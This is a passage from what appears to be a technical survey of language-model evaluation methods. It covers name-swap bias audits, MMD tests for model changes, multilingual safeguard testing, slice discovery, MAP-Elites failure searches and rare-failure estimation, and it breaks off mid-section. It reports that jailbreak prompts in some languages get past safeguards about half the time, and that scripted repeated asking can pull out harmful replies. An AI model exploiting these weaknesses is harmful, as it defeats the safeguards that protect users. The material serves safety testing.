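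The gap in perspectives is much larger. The held-out human reviews covered 97.6% of the perspective clusters, while no model in any set-up covered much more than half. Gemini's reviews with personas, which mentioned almost every aspect that people mention, fell on average into fewer than two of the five clusters. The ranking of the models also changed, since GPT-4.1 mini with personas covered the fewest aspects but the most perspectives.

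The size of this gap is less certain than its direction, because the choice of five clusters is arbitrary and the descriptions use counts of sentences instead of shares. A long review and a short one with the same proportions can therefore fall into different clusters. If the models' reviews were more uniform in length than people's, that alone would put them in fewer clusters.

The star ratings, which can be compared without clustering, show the same pattern. People gave the books an average of 3.52 stars out of five, with a standard deviation of 1.30. GPT-4.1 mini's average was too high with the plain prompt (4.07) but almost the same as people's with personas (3.48). Even then, its standard deviation was only 0.70, so it gave far fewer very good and very bad ratings than people did.

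### The same request under two names

The references so far come from outside the model, but a model's replies can also serve as references for each other. To find out whether a model treats groups differently, a tester can send it the same request twice, changing only a name or another sign of who the user is, and compare the replies.

Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, distinguish this from the more common audit, in which the prompt describes somebody else, such as a job applicant. A model could assess every applicant fairly and still give worse career advice to some of its users. They list three kinds of signal that can reveal who is asking: names and similar surface markers, writing style or dialect, and direct statements such as "I go to church". They recommend keeping the wording of the request identical, choosing signals that occur in real conversations,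 and deciding in advance what to measure. The wording can't stay identical when the signal is dialect.

They tested names in Chile, where researchers had already established which first names and surnames people associate with high and low social status. They combined these into 118 profiles and used each one in Spanish prompts that began with "My name is …", followed by a request for advice in one of nine areas of life. They ran three models at a temperature of 0.

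Averaged over all nine areas, the differences were small and mostly not significant. They were concentrated in employment advice. The effect size d is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. GPT-4o mini wrote more positively to users with high-status names (d = 0.48), and an LLM judge rated those replies as more helpful (d = 0.26). Replies to low-status names contained more hedging, such as "perhaps" (d = 0.23), but also more emphatic words, such as "certainly" (d = 0.27).

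Qwen-2.5 had the opposite bias and replied more positively to low-status names (d = 0.37). The newer Qwen-3.6 had no significant difference in tone. Averaging the three models would have hidden the opposing effects, just as averaging the nine areas nearly hid the one that mattered.

The evidence has weaknesses. The study tested many measures in nine areas on three models, which is bound to produce some significant results by chance, and the researchers did not correct for this across the whole study. People's ratings of helpfulness matched the judge's only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.42). Because the temperature was 0, the study cannot show differences in less likely replies. Names also carry several associations at once, as when a Chilean surname suggests both ethnicity and class, so the study shows how a model reacts to those associations combined.

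Equal replies are not always the right goal either. If a user mentions being a vice-president at a consulting firm, that suggests high status but is also relevant to career advice. Abeliuk and colleagues see no reliable way yet to separate the status signal from the relevant information.

### Which phrases go with which group

Counting hedges only works if the tester already suspects hedging. Desimone and Alonso Alemany (2026), in *Contrastive Analysis of Linguistic Representations in Large Language Model Outputs*, search for revealing phrases without starting from a list. They had Llama 3.3 70B write pairs of stories in Spanish. One prompt might ask for a story about Ana, a blind person who has a work meeting, and the other might change only the description of Ana, to a person wearing glasses.

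They score phrases using pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more common a phrase w is in texts about a group G than in all the texts together:

PMI(w, G) = log(P(w | G) / P(w)).

A phrase's bias score is its PMI with the group of interest minus its PMI with the control group. P(w) cancels out, which leaves

bias score = log(P(w | group of interest) / P(w | control group)).

Suppose "an inspiration" is 30 of the 10,000 phrases in the stories about blind people and 6 of the 10,000 in the control stories. Its share in all the stories is 36/20,000, or 0.0018. With natural logarithms, its PMI is log(0.0030/0.0018) = 0.51 with the first group and log(0.0006/0.0018) = −1.10 with the control group. The bias score is the difference, 0.51 − (−1.10) = 1.61, which is the logarithm of 5 because the phrase is five times as common in the stories about blind people.

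Rare phrases make such scores unstable. If a phrase occurs once in one group and never in the other, its score is infinite. Desimone and Alonso Alemany therefore reduce words to their dictionary forms and combine phrases that have the same content words in any order, so "faced several obstacles" and "obstacles he had faced" count together. They drop single words that occur fewer than 40 times and use lower cutoffs for longer phrases. They also exclude topic words such as "dyslexic".

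In the stories about disabled characters, "anyone can overcome" scored 3.38 and "became an inspiration" 1.57. Phrases more associated with the control stories included "shared laughs" (−0.97) and "enjoy the scenery" (−0.57). None of these phrases is offensive by itself, and a toxicity filter would pass them all. Together they suggest that the model uses disabled characters to teach or inspire other people, but shows characters in the control stories enjoying themselves.

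The method then adds up the scores of the phrases in each three-sentence passage and ranks the passages, so that experts can read the highest-scoring ones and judge whether they are harmful. Experts need to check because a high score isn't always a problem. "Inclusive and accessible" scored 4.42, but it is reasonable to mention accessibility in a story about a blind person. The method replaces infinite scores with the largest finite one. Four phrases tie at exactly 4.42, probably because they never occurred in the control stories and so had infinite scores.

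The threshold for keeping a phrase is low. The researchers dropped phrases scoring between −0.5 and 0.5, and 0.5 was about one standard deviation of the scores they got by splitting the stories at random. If chance scores follow a bell curve, nearly a third of phrases with no real association would be kept. The ranking is a good way to decide what to read, but it doesn't prove that any particular phrase is biased. So far, Desimone and Alonso Alemany have published only this trial with one model.

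### Testing whether a model has changed

A company that updates a model, or a customer who suspects it has been swapped, can use the earlier output as the reference. A simple approach is to compare one feature at a time, as *You've Changed* (2025) does with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The test can detect changes in the average, spread or shape of a feature such as sentence length, but the tester has to choose the right feature.

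Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares texts through a kernel, which is a function k that gives any two texts a similarity score. If P is the old output distribution and Q the new one,

MMD² = (average similarity of two texts from P) + (average similarity of two texts from Q) − 2 × (average similarity of a text from P and a text from Q).

The result is 0 if the versions are the same, since texts are then as similar across versions as within one, and positive if the versions differ, since texts then resemble their own version's output more.

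*AgentProv* (2026), a method for checking which model a provider is really running, uses a very simple kernel. The similarity is 1 if two outputs belong to the same category and 0 if not. Suppose an old version of a model gives the three car-ban recommendations in the shares 50%, 30% and 20%, and a new version gives them in the shares 80%, 15% and 5%:

- Two old replies match with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38.
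- Two new replies match with probability 0.8² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.665.
- An old and a new reply match with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.455.

MMD² = 0.38 + 0.665 − 2 × 0.455 = 0.135. This equals the sum of the squared differences between the shares, 0.3² + 0.15² + 0.15².

With real samples, two batches from the same version also differ a little. A permutation test shows whether the observed distance is larger than chance would produce:

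1. Compute MMD² between the old and new replies.
2. Put all the replies in one pile, shuffle it, and deal it into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Compute MMD² between these groups.
4. Repeat the shuffle B times, for example 999.
5. Calculate p = (1 + number of shuffles with a distance at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1).

If the versions have the same output distribution, the labels "old" and "new" are arbitrary, and the real distance should look like any of the shuffled ones. If four of 999 shuffles give a distance at least as large as the real one, p is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.5%.

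With a tiny sample, you can list every shuffle. Suppose the old version names Zeus four times and the new version names Hera four times. There are 70 ways to split the eight replies into two groups of four, and only two of them put every Zeus in one group and every Hera in the other, so p is 2/70, or about 3%. If each version had given the other's answer once, 34 of the 70 splits would be at least as lopsided, and p would be 49%.

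When the sample includes several prompts, the tester should shuffle replies only within each prompt, because differences between prompts would otherwise add noise. The procedure can also compare two prompts instead of two versions. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) uses it to test whether a small change to a prompt changes the replies, and points out that the test can detect only differences that affect the similarity score.

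The choice of kernel therefore matters a great deal. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared several kernels for detecting changes that providers make to open models, often to save money. A kernel that counts only identical texts can in theory detect any difference, but small samples of long texts contain no duplicates for it to count. The best kernel simply counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies per prompt, its median detection rate for changes such as reduced numerical precision or hidden watermarks was 77.4%.

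Researchers tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar each. Eleven had output distributions that differed from those of the models Meta had released. At the 5% false-alarm rate the researchers used in their simulations, chance would explain only one or two of these. Some services were further from the official model than a different language model would have been.

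A positive result shows that a model's output has changed, but not whether the model has become worse. When Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model briefly on computer code, the test also detected a change in how it continued Wikipedia articles. Almost any update will therefore give a positive result if the test is sensitive enough, and the developer still has to find out what changed.

### Comparing a model with real text

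The reference for an MMD test can also be human writing. In *Open CDLM*, Jiang and colleagues propose Kernel Text Discrepancy (KTD), which is MMD² with a kernel designed for long texts. They run each text through GPT-2 and record two things: how the internal states for its tokens are distributed, and the state at the last token. This gives each text a long list of numbers, φ. The similarity of two texts is

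exp(−(distance between φ(x) and φ(y))² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical lists and approaches 0 as they move apart. The constant σ sets how fast it falls.

KTD detected the repetition that perplexity and within-text word entropy missed. It was 1.020 for 1,024 copies of one passage and 0.939 for 1,024 versions of one article with different names and numbers, compared with a baseline of about zero for two separate sets of real texts.

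Ranking trained models by KTD instead of generative perplexity also changes their order. ELF, a diffusion model, had the best generative perplexity of those tested (7.30, against 35.36 for an ordinary left-to-right model), but its KTD was worse (0.088, against 0.017). A lower KTD is not always better, because a generator that avoided the bad writing found on the web would score worse.

### Why a 1% failure disappears

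If an update makes a model produce dangerous advice in 1% of its replies and leaves the other 99% as they were, MMD² will barely change.

For any valid kernel, each text can be described by a list of numbers φ such that the similarity of two texts is the dot product of their lists. KTD's kernel needs an infinitely long list, but the algebra is the same. Let μ be the average list for a distribution. MMD² is then the squared distance between the two distributions' averages, |μ_new − μ_old|².

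If the new version behaves like the old one with probability 1 − e and produces failures with probability e, its average is

μ_new = (1 − e)μ_old + e μ_fail.

Subtracting μ_old gives

μ_new − μ_old = e(μ_fail − μ_old),

and squaring both sides gives

MMD²(old, new) = e² × MMD²(old, failures).

With KTD's kernel, every similarity is between 0 and 1, so MMD² between any two distributions is at most 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, even if the failures look nothing like normal replies. For e = 1%, the change is at most 0.01² × 2 = 0.0002, a tenth of the 0.002 gap that Jiang and colleagues measured between two ways of sampling from the same diffusion model.

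The car-ban example gives the same result. If 1% of the old version's replies turn into a new category of dangerous advice, the shares become 49.5%, 29.7%, 19.8% and 1%. The squared differences add up to 0.000138, about a thousand times smaller than the 0.135 for the shift towards a full ban, but a developer might well care more about the dangerous advice.

Missing output is just as easy to overlook. If the new version stops producing a kind of text that made up 1% of the old version's output, the same algebra applies and the limit on MMD² is again 0.0002. The Jensen–Shannon divergence shrinks more slowly as a category gets rarer, roughly in proportion to e instead of e². If a new category's share fell from 1% to 0.1%, the divergence would fall from about 0.005 bits to 0.0005 bits, while the limit on MMD² would fall from 0.0002 to 0.000002.

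Simple counting does much better. If the old version never gave dangerous advice and the new one does so 1% of the time, 1,000 new replies will contain about ten cases. Jiang and colleagues therefore recommend naming the important categories in advance, reporting each one's frequency alongside the overall distance, and, if a category never appears, listing it as missing.

When a tester checks 50 categories with a 5% false-alarm rate for each, two or three will seem to have changed by chance. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), which tests whether a modified model performs worse than the original, addresses this problem with the same shuffling idea. Both models answer the same questions, so each shuffle swaps the two models' scores on a random selection of questions. After each shuffle, the tester records only the largest drop on any task, measured in standard errors. If the largest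 real drop exceeds 95% of these recorded drops, chance is an unlikely explanation, however many tasks there are. This test can detect a collapse in one task that an average over all of them would dilute.

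## Finding the regions where a model fails

In the earlier example, the tester could see that all 20 of the model's failures were about medication because every prompt had a topic label. Testers who have such categories can compare failure rates between them, but real failures often share something that nobody thought to label. If testers have only a sample of outputs marked as good or bad, software can search it for groups with many failures. If the sample may not contain the prompts that expose a failure, a program can write new prompts and keep those that make the model fail.

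### Categories chosen in advance

Government institutes from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and several other countries jointly tested the safeguards of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports results for five kinds of harm: violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property, and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its instructions). On average, human annotators judged 85.1% of one model's replies acceptable and 73.7% of the other's.

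Some combinations of language and harm were much worse. For jailbreak prompts in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable replies only about half the time. A breakdown by language alone would have hidden this, because every language averaged above 80% for the first model and above 60% for the second. It would also have hidden a weakness in English on privacy. Safeguards generally worked slightly better in English than in other languages, but on privacy the acceptability rate for English was about 8% below that of the best non-English language for one model and 14% below for the other.

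The institutes ran each test only once, and translation can change what a prompt tests. For example, one prompt treated T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as a copyrighted work, but its copyright has expired in Canada, whose law the annotators applied to the Cantonese replies. Relying on an LLM judge would have added another problem, because it disagreed with the annotators on up to 18.9% of replies in a given language. Outside English, it was least reliable on jailbreak prompts, where the models were also weakest. It often accepted replies that began with a warning but then gave harmful content.

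Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicSafe*, tested ten models on 500 prompts in each of 12 South Asian languages. A quarter of the prompts were harmless, and the rest concerned subjects such as caste, religion, health and politics. GPT-4o labelled the 60,000 replies. These are the results for five of the models and the average of all ten:

| Model | Safe | Unsafe | Refusal | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
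| Grok-3 | 83.7% | 1.0% | 12.4% | 3.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4% | 2.6% | 27.1% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 58.5% | 20.7% | 16.1% | 4.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 12.9% | 45.5% | 35.3% | 6.4% |
| Qwen 1.5 | 4.6% | 49.5% | 16.0% | 30.0% |
| Average of ten | 50.5% | 18.7% | 18.4% | 12.4% |

All ten models were more than five points away from the average of 50.5% safe replies. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o Mini had nearly the same share of safe replies, but Claude refused more often and GPT-4o Mini gave about eight times as many unsafe replies. Mistral both gave many unsafe replies and refused 61.6% of the harmless prompts in Punjabi.

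In the study, a model's replies to the same prompt got the same label in all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time. A single different label breaks the agreement, so this rate can be low even when most of the replies share a label. If each translation independently got the prompt's usual label 85% of the time, all 12 would agree for only 0.85¹², or 14%, of prompts. Some of the differences must also come from the labelling, because the judge's agreement with human annotators was moderate (a kappa of 0.64) and the definitions overlap, so a clear refusal could count as either "safe" or "refusal".

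Dividing a test set into more categories leaves fewer examples in each. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), an audit of a content moderation system, found that the system wrongly flagged two of 12 harmless items (17%) whose language it could not identify, compared with four of 46 (9%) in English. The 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from 5% to 45%. None of the six comparisons between language groups was statistically significant, and the auditors could not collect more items because the test set was fixed.

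### Letting software propose the groups

Slice discovery is useful when nobody knows which categories matter. It takes outputs already marked as successes or failures, groups them by their features or embeddings, and looks for groups with unusually many failures. A person or an LLM then describes each group. *EvalTree* (2025), for example, reports weaknesses as descriptions of capabilities, such as "analyzing geometric relationships using trigonometric principles". A tester can use such a description to write new prompts of the same kind and check whether the model fails on those too.

 

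Embeddings tend to group texts by topic, which may not be what the failures have in common. *FailureScope* (2026) therefore grouped 1,253 hard tasks mainly by which of 18 models failed them, producing 25 groups that mixed tasks from different benchmarks. The groups were only loosely separated (a silhouette score of 0.119, where 1 would mean completely distinct groups), but randomly shuffled results did not produce a comparable structure.

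In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) compared pairs of models on about 80 million words of existing text. A model does badly here when it gives a low probability to the word the writer used. For each word, they combined an embedding of the word in its context with the two models' probabilities for it, then trained a sparse autoencoder on the results. The embedding has 768 numbers and the probabilities are only two, so they gave the probabilities more weight so that they would still affect what the autoencoder learned.

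Each of the autoencoder's features picks out a group of words, such as "were" in the phrase "if you were". For each feature, Tjuatja and Neubig looked at up to 50 of the words that activated it most strongly. They kept the feature if the median difference between the two models' probabilities for those words was above 0.1, or if one model's probability was typically more than 2.7 times the other's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then described the groups, and the researchers corrected or discarded bad descriptions.

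The results differed a good deal from what average perplexity would suggest. The chat version of Llama 2 7B had a much worse perplexity than the base version (13.9 against 9.9), but it did better on 17 of the 26 groups found, including conversational phrases. Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models of the same size had almost identical perplexities, yet comparing them produced more groups than any other comparison.

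To check whether these differences also appear in what the models write, Tjuatja and Neubig generated 500 new texts with each of the 13-billion-parameter models. They predicted which model would more often use each of eight strings, such as tabs or commas. Six predictions held at the 5% significance level, compared with an average of 0.4 expected by chance. One of the other two strings, "morrow" (as in "to-morrow"), never appeared in these texts. In 5,000 texts from each model, Llama wrote it 20 times and OLMo never did.

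Another approach is to have a person label only the most informative examples. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) start with a few examples labelled as inside or outside a slice. They train a classifier on these, have the person label an example whose classification is uncertain, and repeat. They tested this on online comments that people had labelled for toxicity, using Llama 3.1's internal representations of the text. For a slice based on readers' "disagree" reactions, the best version reached 85.8% accuracy using 250 of a possible 12,504 labels.

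That is a large saving in labour, though its size varied between slices. A few hundred labels were enough for comments about women or Christians, which share obvious vocabulary, but classifiers for some slices based on readers' reactions hardly improved with fewer than 1,000. Accuracy is also hard to interpret unless we know how common a slice is. If a slice contains 10% of comments, a classifier that puts nothing in it is 90% accurate. And because people had defined all these slices beforehand, the experiment shows how little labelling a person needs to mark out a slice they recognise. It doesn't show whether the method would find one that nobody had thought of.

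### Fifty slices and no real difference

Any search through many slices will find some that look bad by chance. Suppose a tester divides 1,000 prompts into 50 slices of 20, and the model's true failure rate is 5% in every slice. The binomial distribution gives the number of slices to expect with each result:

| Failures out of 20 | Observed rate | Chance for one slice | Expected slices out of 50 |
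|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 35.8% | 17.9 |
| 1 | 5% | 37.7% | 18.9 |
| 2 | 10% | 18.9% | 9.4 |
| 3 | 15% | 6.0% | 3.0 |
| 4 or more | 20% or more | 1.6% | 0.8 |

On average, 0.8 of the 50 slices will have a failure rate at least four times the true rate. The chance of getting at least one such slice is 1 − 0.984⁵⁰, or about 55%. The worst slice would therefore be a result of chance more often than not, and an LLM could probably generate a plausible explanation for it.

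The remedy is to test the suspicious slice on new prompts. A slice with a true failure rate of 5% has only a 1.6% chance of producing four or more failures in 20 new prompts. But 20 prompts are too few to confirm a real problem reliably, since a slice with a true failure rate of 20% would reach four failures only 59% of the time. With 100 new prompts and a threshold of 12 failures, the 5% slice would reach that threshold 0.4% of the time and the 20% slice 99% of the time.

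If new prompts are unavailable, the tester can set a stricter standard. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure works with p-values, which here are the chances of getting at least that many failures if the true rate is 5%. The tester sorts the L slices from the smallest p-value to the largest, finds the last position r where

p ≤ q × r/L,

and reports the first r slices. If the tests are independent, at most a share q of the reported slices will be false on average. With 50 slices and q = 10%, a single bad slice needs a p-value below 0.002, which takes six failures out of 20. But if eight slices each had four failures, all eight would pass, because their p-value of 0.0159 is just under 0.1 × 8/50 = 0.016. Luck would explain only about one of them.

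Automatic searches usually examine far more than 50 slices. Twenty yes/no features define 9,920 slices with up to three conditions, such as "long, mentions a date and is not a question". Many of these slices overlap, so their tests are not independent. *SubROC* (2025) looks for subgroups where a classifier's performance is unusual. It searches one half of the data, tests what it finds on the other half, and applies a stricter correction that allows for overlap.

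Picking the best group can exaggerate a gap, just as picking the worst can. The joint test compared privacy results in English with those in the best of the other languages. If ten languages all had a true acceptability rate of 85%, with 148 independent prompts each, the best of the other nine would still beat English by about four points on average, by chance. The 8% gap is therefore weaker evidence of a real difference than it looks.

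### How many discoveries survive

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, measured how much of this luck affects real tests. They start with a list of yes/no properties of the questions, such as being long, and compare the model's error rates on questions with and without each one. Then they shuffle the yes/no labels at random to create "decoy" properties that cannot have any real connection to the errors. For any threshold, they estimate the share of false findings as

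(number of real properties × share of decoys that pass) / (number of real properties that pass).

If 5% of decoys pass and there are 40 real properties, about two real properties should pass by luck. If eight pass, the estimated share that passed by luck is 2/8, or 25%. Repantis and colleagues use the lowest threshold that keeps this estimate at or below 10%. They then check the properties that pass on questions they had set aside, and require a difference of at least ten points in the same direction.

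The method worked on a test with a built-in difficulty. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find codes in a set of linked tables, and its error rate was 7.5% when this took one lookup and 65% when it took three. The method confirmed this pattern and five others, four of which also involved long chains of lookups.

The method confirmed no failure regions on two public benchmarks. In a separate analysis of one of them, LongBench v2, 20 of 34 properties had error differences of at least ten points. Only one of the 20, with a difference of 36 points, exceeded 95% of the decoys, and its difference shrank to 5 points on the questions set aside. SliceLine, a search program that does not make these checks, found groups of questions in the same benchmark with error rates of 85% to 93%, compared with 51% overall.

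However, the errors may still have followed a pattern that the method failed to confirm. In simulations with samples of 115 to 160 questions, it confirmed real differences of 5 to 15 points less than 10% of the time. The difference had to be at least 36 points for the method to confirm it about 80% of the time. A small test that avoids false alarms will therefore miss most moderate problems.

LLMs that investigate other models are especially prone to false alarms. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish failure cases (individual examples) from failure modes (patterns that predict what the model will do on new inputs). They gave LLM investigators tasks such as finding when a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, then tested each claimed pattern on 100 new queries. Depending on the method, an estimated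 40% to nearly 100% of the claimed patterns were false.

When the researchers reserved half the queries for testing the claims and applied a procedure related to Benjamini–Hochberg, the share of false claims fell to about 10%, their target. With the same total number of queries, this also reduced the number of true patterns found by 36% on average. They recovered some of that loss with a method that adjusts its standard of evidence to the number of patterns tested, rather than to a maximum fixed in advance.

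### Searching a grid for the worst cases

All these methods depend on the prompts in the sample. If none of them asks about medication, no analysis will find a problem with medication. A search algorithm called MAP-Elites gets around this by creating new test cases as it goes. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, introduced it for problems such as designing the fastest possible robot for every combination of height and weight. It works as follows:

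1. Choose some features and divide the space they define into cells. Choose a score to maximise.
2. Create some random candidates, score them, and put each in the cell that matches its features. If several belong in one cell, keep only the best.
3. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a slightly changed copy of its candidate.
4. Score the copy and find its cell. If that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring candidate, store the copy there. Otherwise discard it.
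5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the time or budget runs out.

To look for failures, the tester scores each input by how badly the model fails on it, so the search keeps the inputs that cause the worst failures. Suppose the model summarises news articles, the features are the article's length and the number of people it names, and the score is the number of invented facts in the summary. The search might take a 300-word article that names two people and add a third person. If the summary of the new article contains three invented facts, and the summary of the article already stored for 300 words and three people contained only two, the new article replaces the stored one.

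A search for the single worst failure tends to return many versions of the same one. MAP-Elites prevents this by keeping a candidate in every cell. This can also improve the search, because a small change to one cell's candidate may produce the best candidate for another. In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026), MAP-Elites found failures in 40% of the 25 cells, compared with 12% for a search that pursued only the worst failure. But making random changes and trying every cell both reached 48%, so MAP-Elites makes more sense for grids that are too large to check cell by cell.

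Game researchers use the same algorithm to generate levels. *Procedural Content Generation through Quality Diversity* (Gravina, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019) points out that running the algorithm also performs an expressive range analysis, since it ends with a map of the levels it can make. In one project, Khalifa and colleagues generated short *Super Mario Bros.* scenes and mapped them by which of six game mechanics the player used. Some cells stayed empty because the mechanics depended on one another. For example, Mario cannot kill an enemy without jumping.

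Smith and Whitehead's histograms count how many of a generator's ordinary outputs land in each cell, whereas a MAP-Elites map shows the most extreme candidate that a search found for each cell. On a MAP-Elites map, a cell where one prompt in 10,000 causes a failure can look the same as a cell where half of them do. The share of cells with failures is therefore not a failure rate, and it can rise simply because the search runs for longer. It can still show large differences between models tested in the same way. *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that 93.9% of filled cells were above its failure threshold for one model, 64.3% for another and 0% for a third.

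Randomness in the replies makes the map look worse still. If every prompt in a cell has a 1% chance of producing a bad reply, a search that tries 100 of them has a 63% chance of finding at least one failure, which it then stores. The tester can run each stored prompt again to see whether the failure recurs. To estimate how often ordinary users would encounter such failures, the tester needs an estimate of each prompt's failure probability and a realistic mix of prompts.

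### What a filled grid proves

After finding failures, a developer usually retrains the model to remove them. Shihab and Afrin show that dealing with 96% of the cells can leave more than 4% of the danger. They studied process reward models, which grade each step of another model's reasoning, and looked for changes that make a correct solution wrong but raise its grade. They measured a failure's severity by how much the grade rose, on a scale from 0 to 1.

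They distinguish between cells the search has visited, cells where it has found a failure (exploited cells), and cells the developer has repaired. A visited cell with no known failure may still contain one. An exploited cell may contain failures besides the one stored, so training on that example isn't enough to count the cell as repaired. The developer also needs a proven upper limit on how severe any failure in the cell can be. A new search that finds no failures is evidence of a repair but doesn't establish that limit.

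Suppose the developer has repaired a share ρ of the cells, so that nothing in them has a severity above ε. Let U be the highest severity in the other cells before retraining, and let ζ be the most that retraining has worsened any of them. Then:

- The share of cells with a severity above ε is at most 1 − ρ.
- The average of the cells' worst severities is at most ρε + (1 − ρ)(U + ζ).
- The worst severity anywhere is at most ε or U + ζ, whichever is larger.

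For example, if 96 of 100 cells have a limit of 0.02, the other four can reach 0.9, and retraining made nothing worse, the average severity is at most 0.96 × 0.02 + 0.04 × 0.9 ≈ 0.055, but the worst can still be 0.9. The covered share ρ appears in the first two limits but not the third.

No formula based only on the covered share could fix this. If every cell in a grid has the same severity and the developer perfectly repairs all but one, the worst severity does not change, however many cells the grid has.

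Shihab and Afrin demonstrated this on an artificial grid of 576 cells whose severities they knew, with the worst set to 1. They ran MAP-Elites and treated every cell it reached as repaired, reducing its severity to 0.017:

| Candidates tested | Cells covered | Worst remaining severity |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 29% | 1.00 |
| 500 | 55% | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 0.95 |
| 2,000 | 96% | 0.62 |
| 4,000 | 99.8% | 0.15 |
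| 8,000 | 100% | 0.017 |

Raising coverage from 55% to 82% did not reduce the worst remaining severity. At 96% coverage, it was 0.62, about 15 times the 0.04 expected if it shrank in proportion to the uncovered share. When only one cell remained unrepaired, its severity was 0.15. These repairs were perfect by construction, whereas retraining a real model might fix a cell only partly or damage another.

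A limit on the worst case requires two further things. The first is a distance between any two possible failures. The second is a smoothness assumption, which says that severity changes by at most L for each unit of distance. Let r be the greatest distance from any possible failure to the nearest tested example. If every tested example has a severity of at most ε after retraining, then

worst severity ≤ ε + L × r.

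Any possible failure lies within r of some tested example, whose severity is at most ε. Severity can rise by at most L × r over that distance, so no failure can have a severity above ε + L × r. With ε = 0.02, L = 2 and r = 0.1, this limit is 0.22. Testing more examples lowers the limit only if it reduces r, so another hundred examples close to those already tested would leave it unchanged.

For text, both L and r are very hard to determine. Adding "not" to a question can reverse the correct answer, so two prompts that are close by most measures can produce very different failures. Shihab and Afrin tried the formula on a real reward model with a grid of 25 cells, setting L to 0.46, the steepest change they had observed. The limit was 0.48 whether they checked the top 5, 10, 15 or 20 cells, because a whole type of change remained untested and r stayed at 1. Checking all 25 reduced the limit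 to 0.02. They do not consider even that a guarantee, because they measured distance between cells instead of complete problems, and the true L could be higher than any change they observed.

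## Estimating how often rare failures occur

A search can turn up prompts that make a model fail, but a developer also needs to know how often users will run into such failures. Suppose every reply has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. A test of 1,000 replies would have only a 0.1% chance of including a harmful one. A service that answers a million queries a day would produce one harmful reply a day on average. The chance of at least one on any given day would be

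1 − 0.999999ⁿ, with n = 1,000,000,

or about 63%. Over a week it would be 99.9%. Ruling out a rate this low by plain sampling is slow, since the 3/n limit requires about three million replies without a failure.

### One reply against 10,000

Most safety tests draw only one reply, or a few, to each of many prompts. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured what this can miss. They took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public safety test, and sent them to five open models with no attempt to trick the models into complying. They drew one reply to each request by always picking the likeliest token, then 10,000 replies to each at a temperature of 1.0. An LLM judge decided which replies were harmful. This table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful reply:

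| Model | One reply | 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking of the models also depended on how many replies the researchers drew per request. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B up to about 1,000 replies per request, and to more requests beyond that.

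Some of the increase may come from the higher temperature, because the comparison changed both the temperature and the number of replies. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that repeated runs of the same prompt switched between refusing and complying more often at higher temperatures, with the average rate rising from 7.8% at a temperature of 0 to 19.4% at 1.0. Even at 1.0, a single reply agreed with the verdict from many samples 90.3% of the time, and the paper recommends drawing at least three replies per prompt. That is sensible for finding a model's usual behavior, but three replies would catch a one-in-a-thousand failure only 0.3% of the time.

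### What "at least one" means

The 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of requests that drew at least one harmful reply in 10,000 tries, so it doesn't measure how often the model's replies are harmful. A model would score about 74% if every reply to every request had a 1 in 7,400 chance of being harmful, or if it always complied with 74% of the requests and never with the rest.

The figure shows how many requests would eventually produce a harmful reply if someone kept asking. This matters if a determined person can use a script to repeat a request and discard the refusals. Someone who asks once faces the average probability of a harmful reply, which may be thousands of times lower.

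Errors by the judge also add up over 10,000 replies. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests would have at least one flagged reply even if the model always refused.

An invented example shows why rankings can change. Model A always fails on 2% of requests and never on the others. Model B has a 0.1% chance of failing on every request. The expected shares of requests with at least one failure are:

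| | One reply | 1,000 replies | 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Model B | 0.1% | 63% | 99.995% |

Model B is 20 times safer for people who ask once, but only Model A would hold out against persistent asking on most requests.

### Drawing from a second model

Estimating the probability of a harmful reply to each request is more informative. For a given request, let p(x) be the probability that the model under test, called the target, gives reply x, and let h(x) be 1 if x is harmful and 0 otherwise. The probability of a harmful reply is then Σ p(x)h(x), summed over all possible replies.

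Suppose the probability of a harmful reply is 0.001. About 61% of the time, 500 plain draws would contain no harmful replies, and the estimate would be zero. If they contained exactly one, the estimate would be 0.002, twice the true value.

Importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events, draws the replies from a second model in which harmful replies are more common, then corrects for the difference. If q(x) is the probability that the second model gives reply x, the estimate from k draws is

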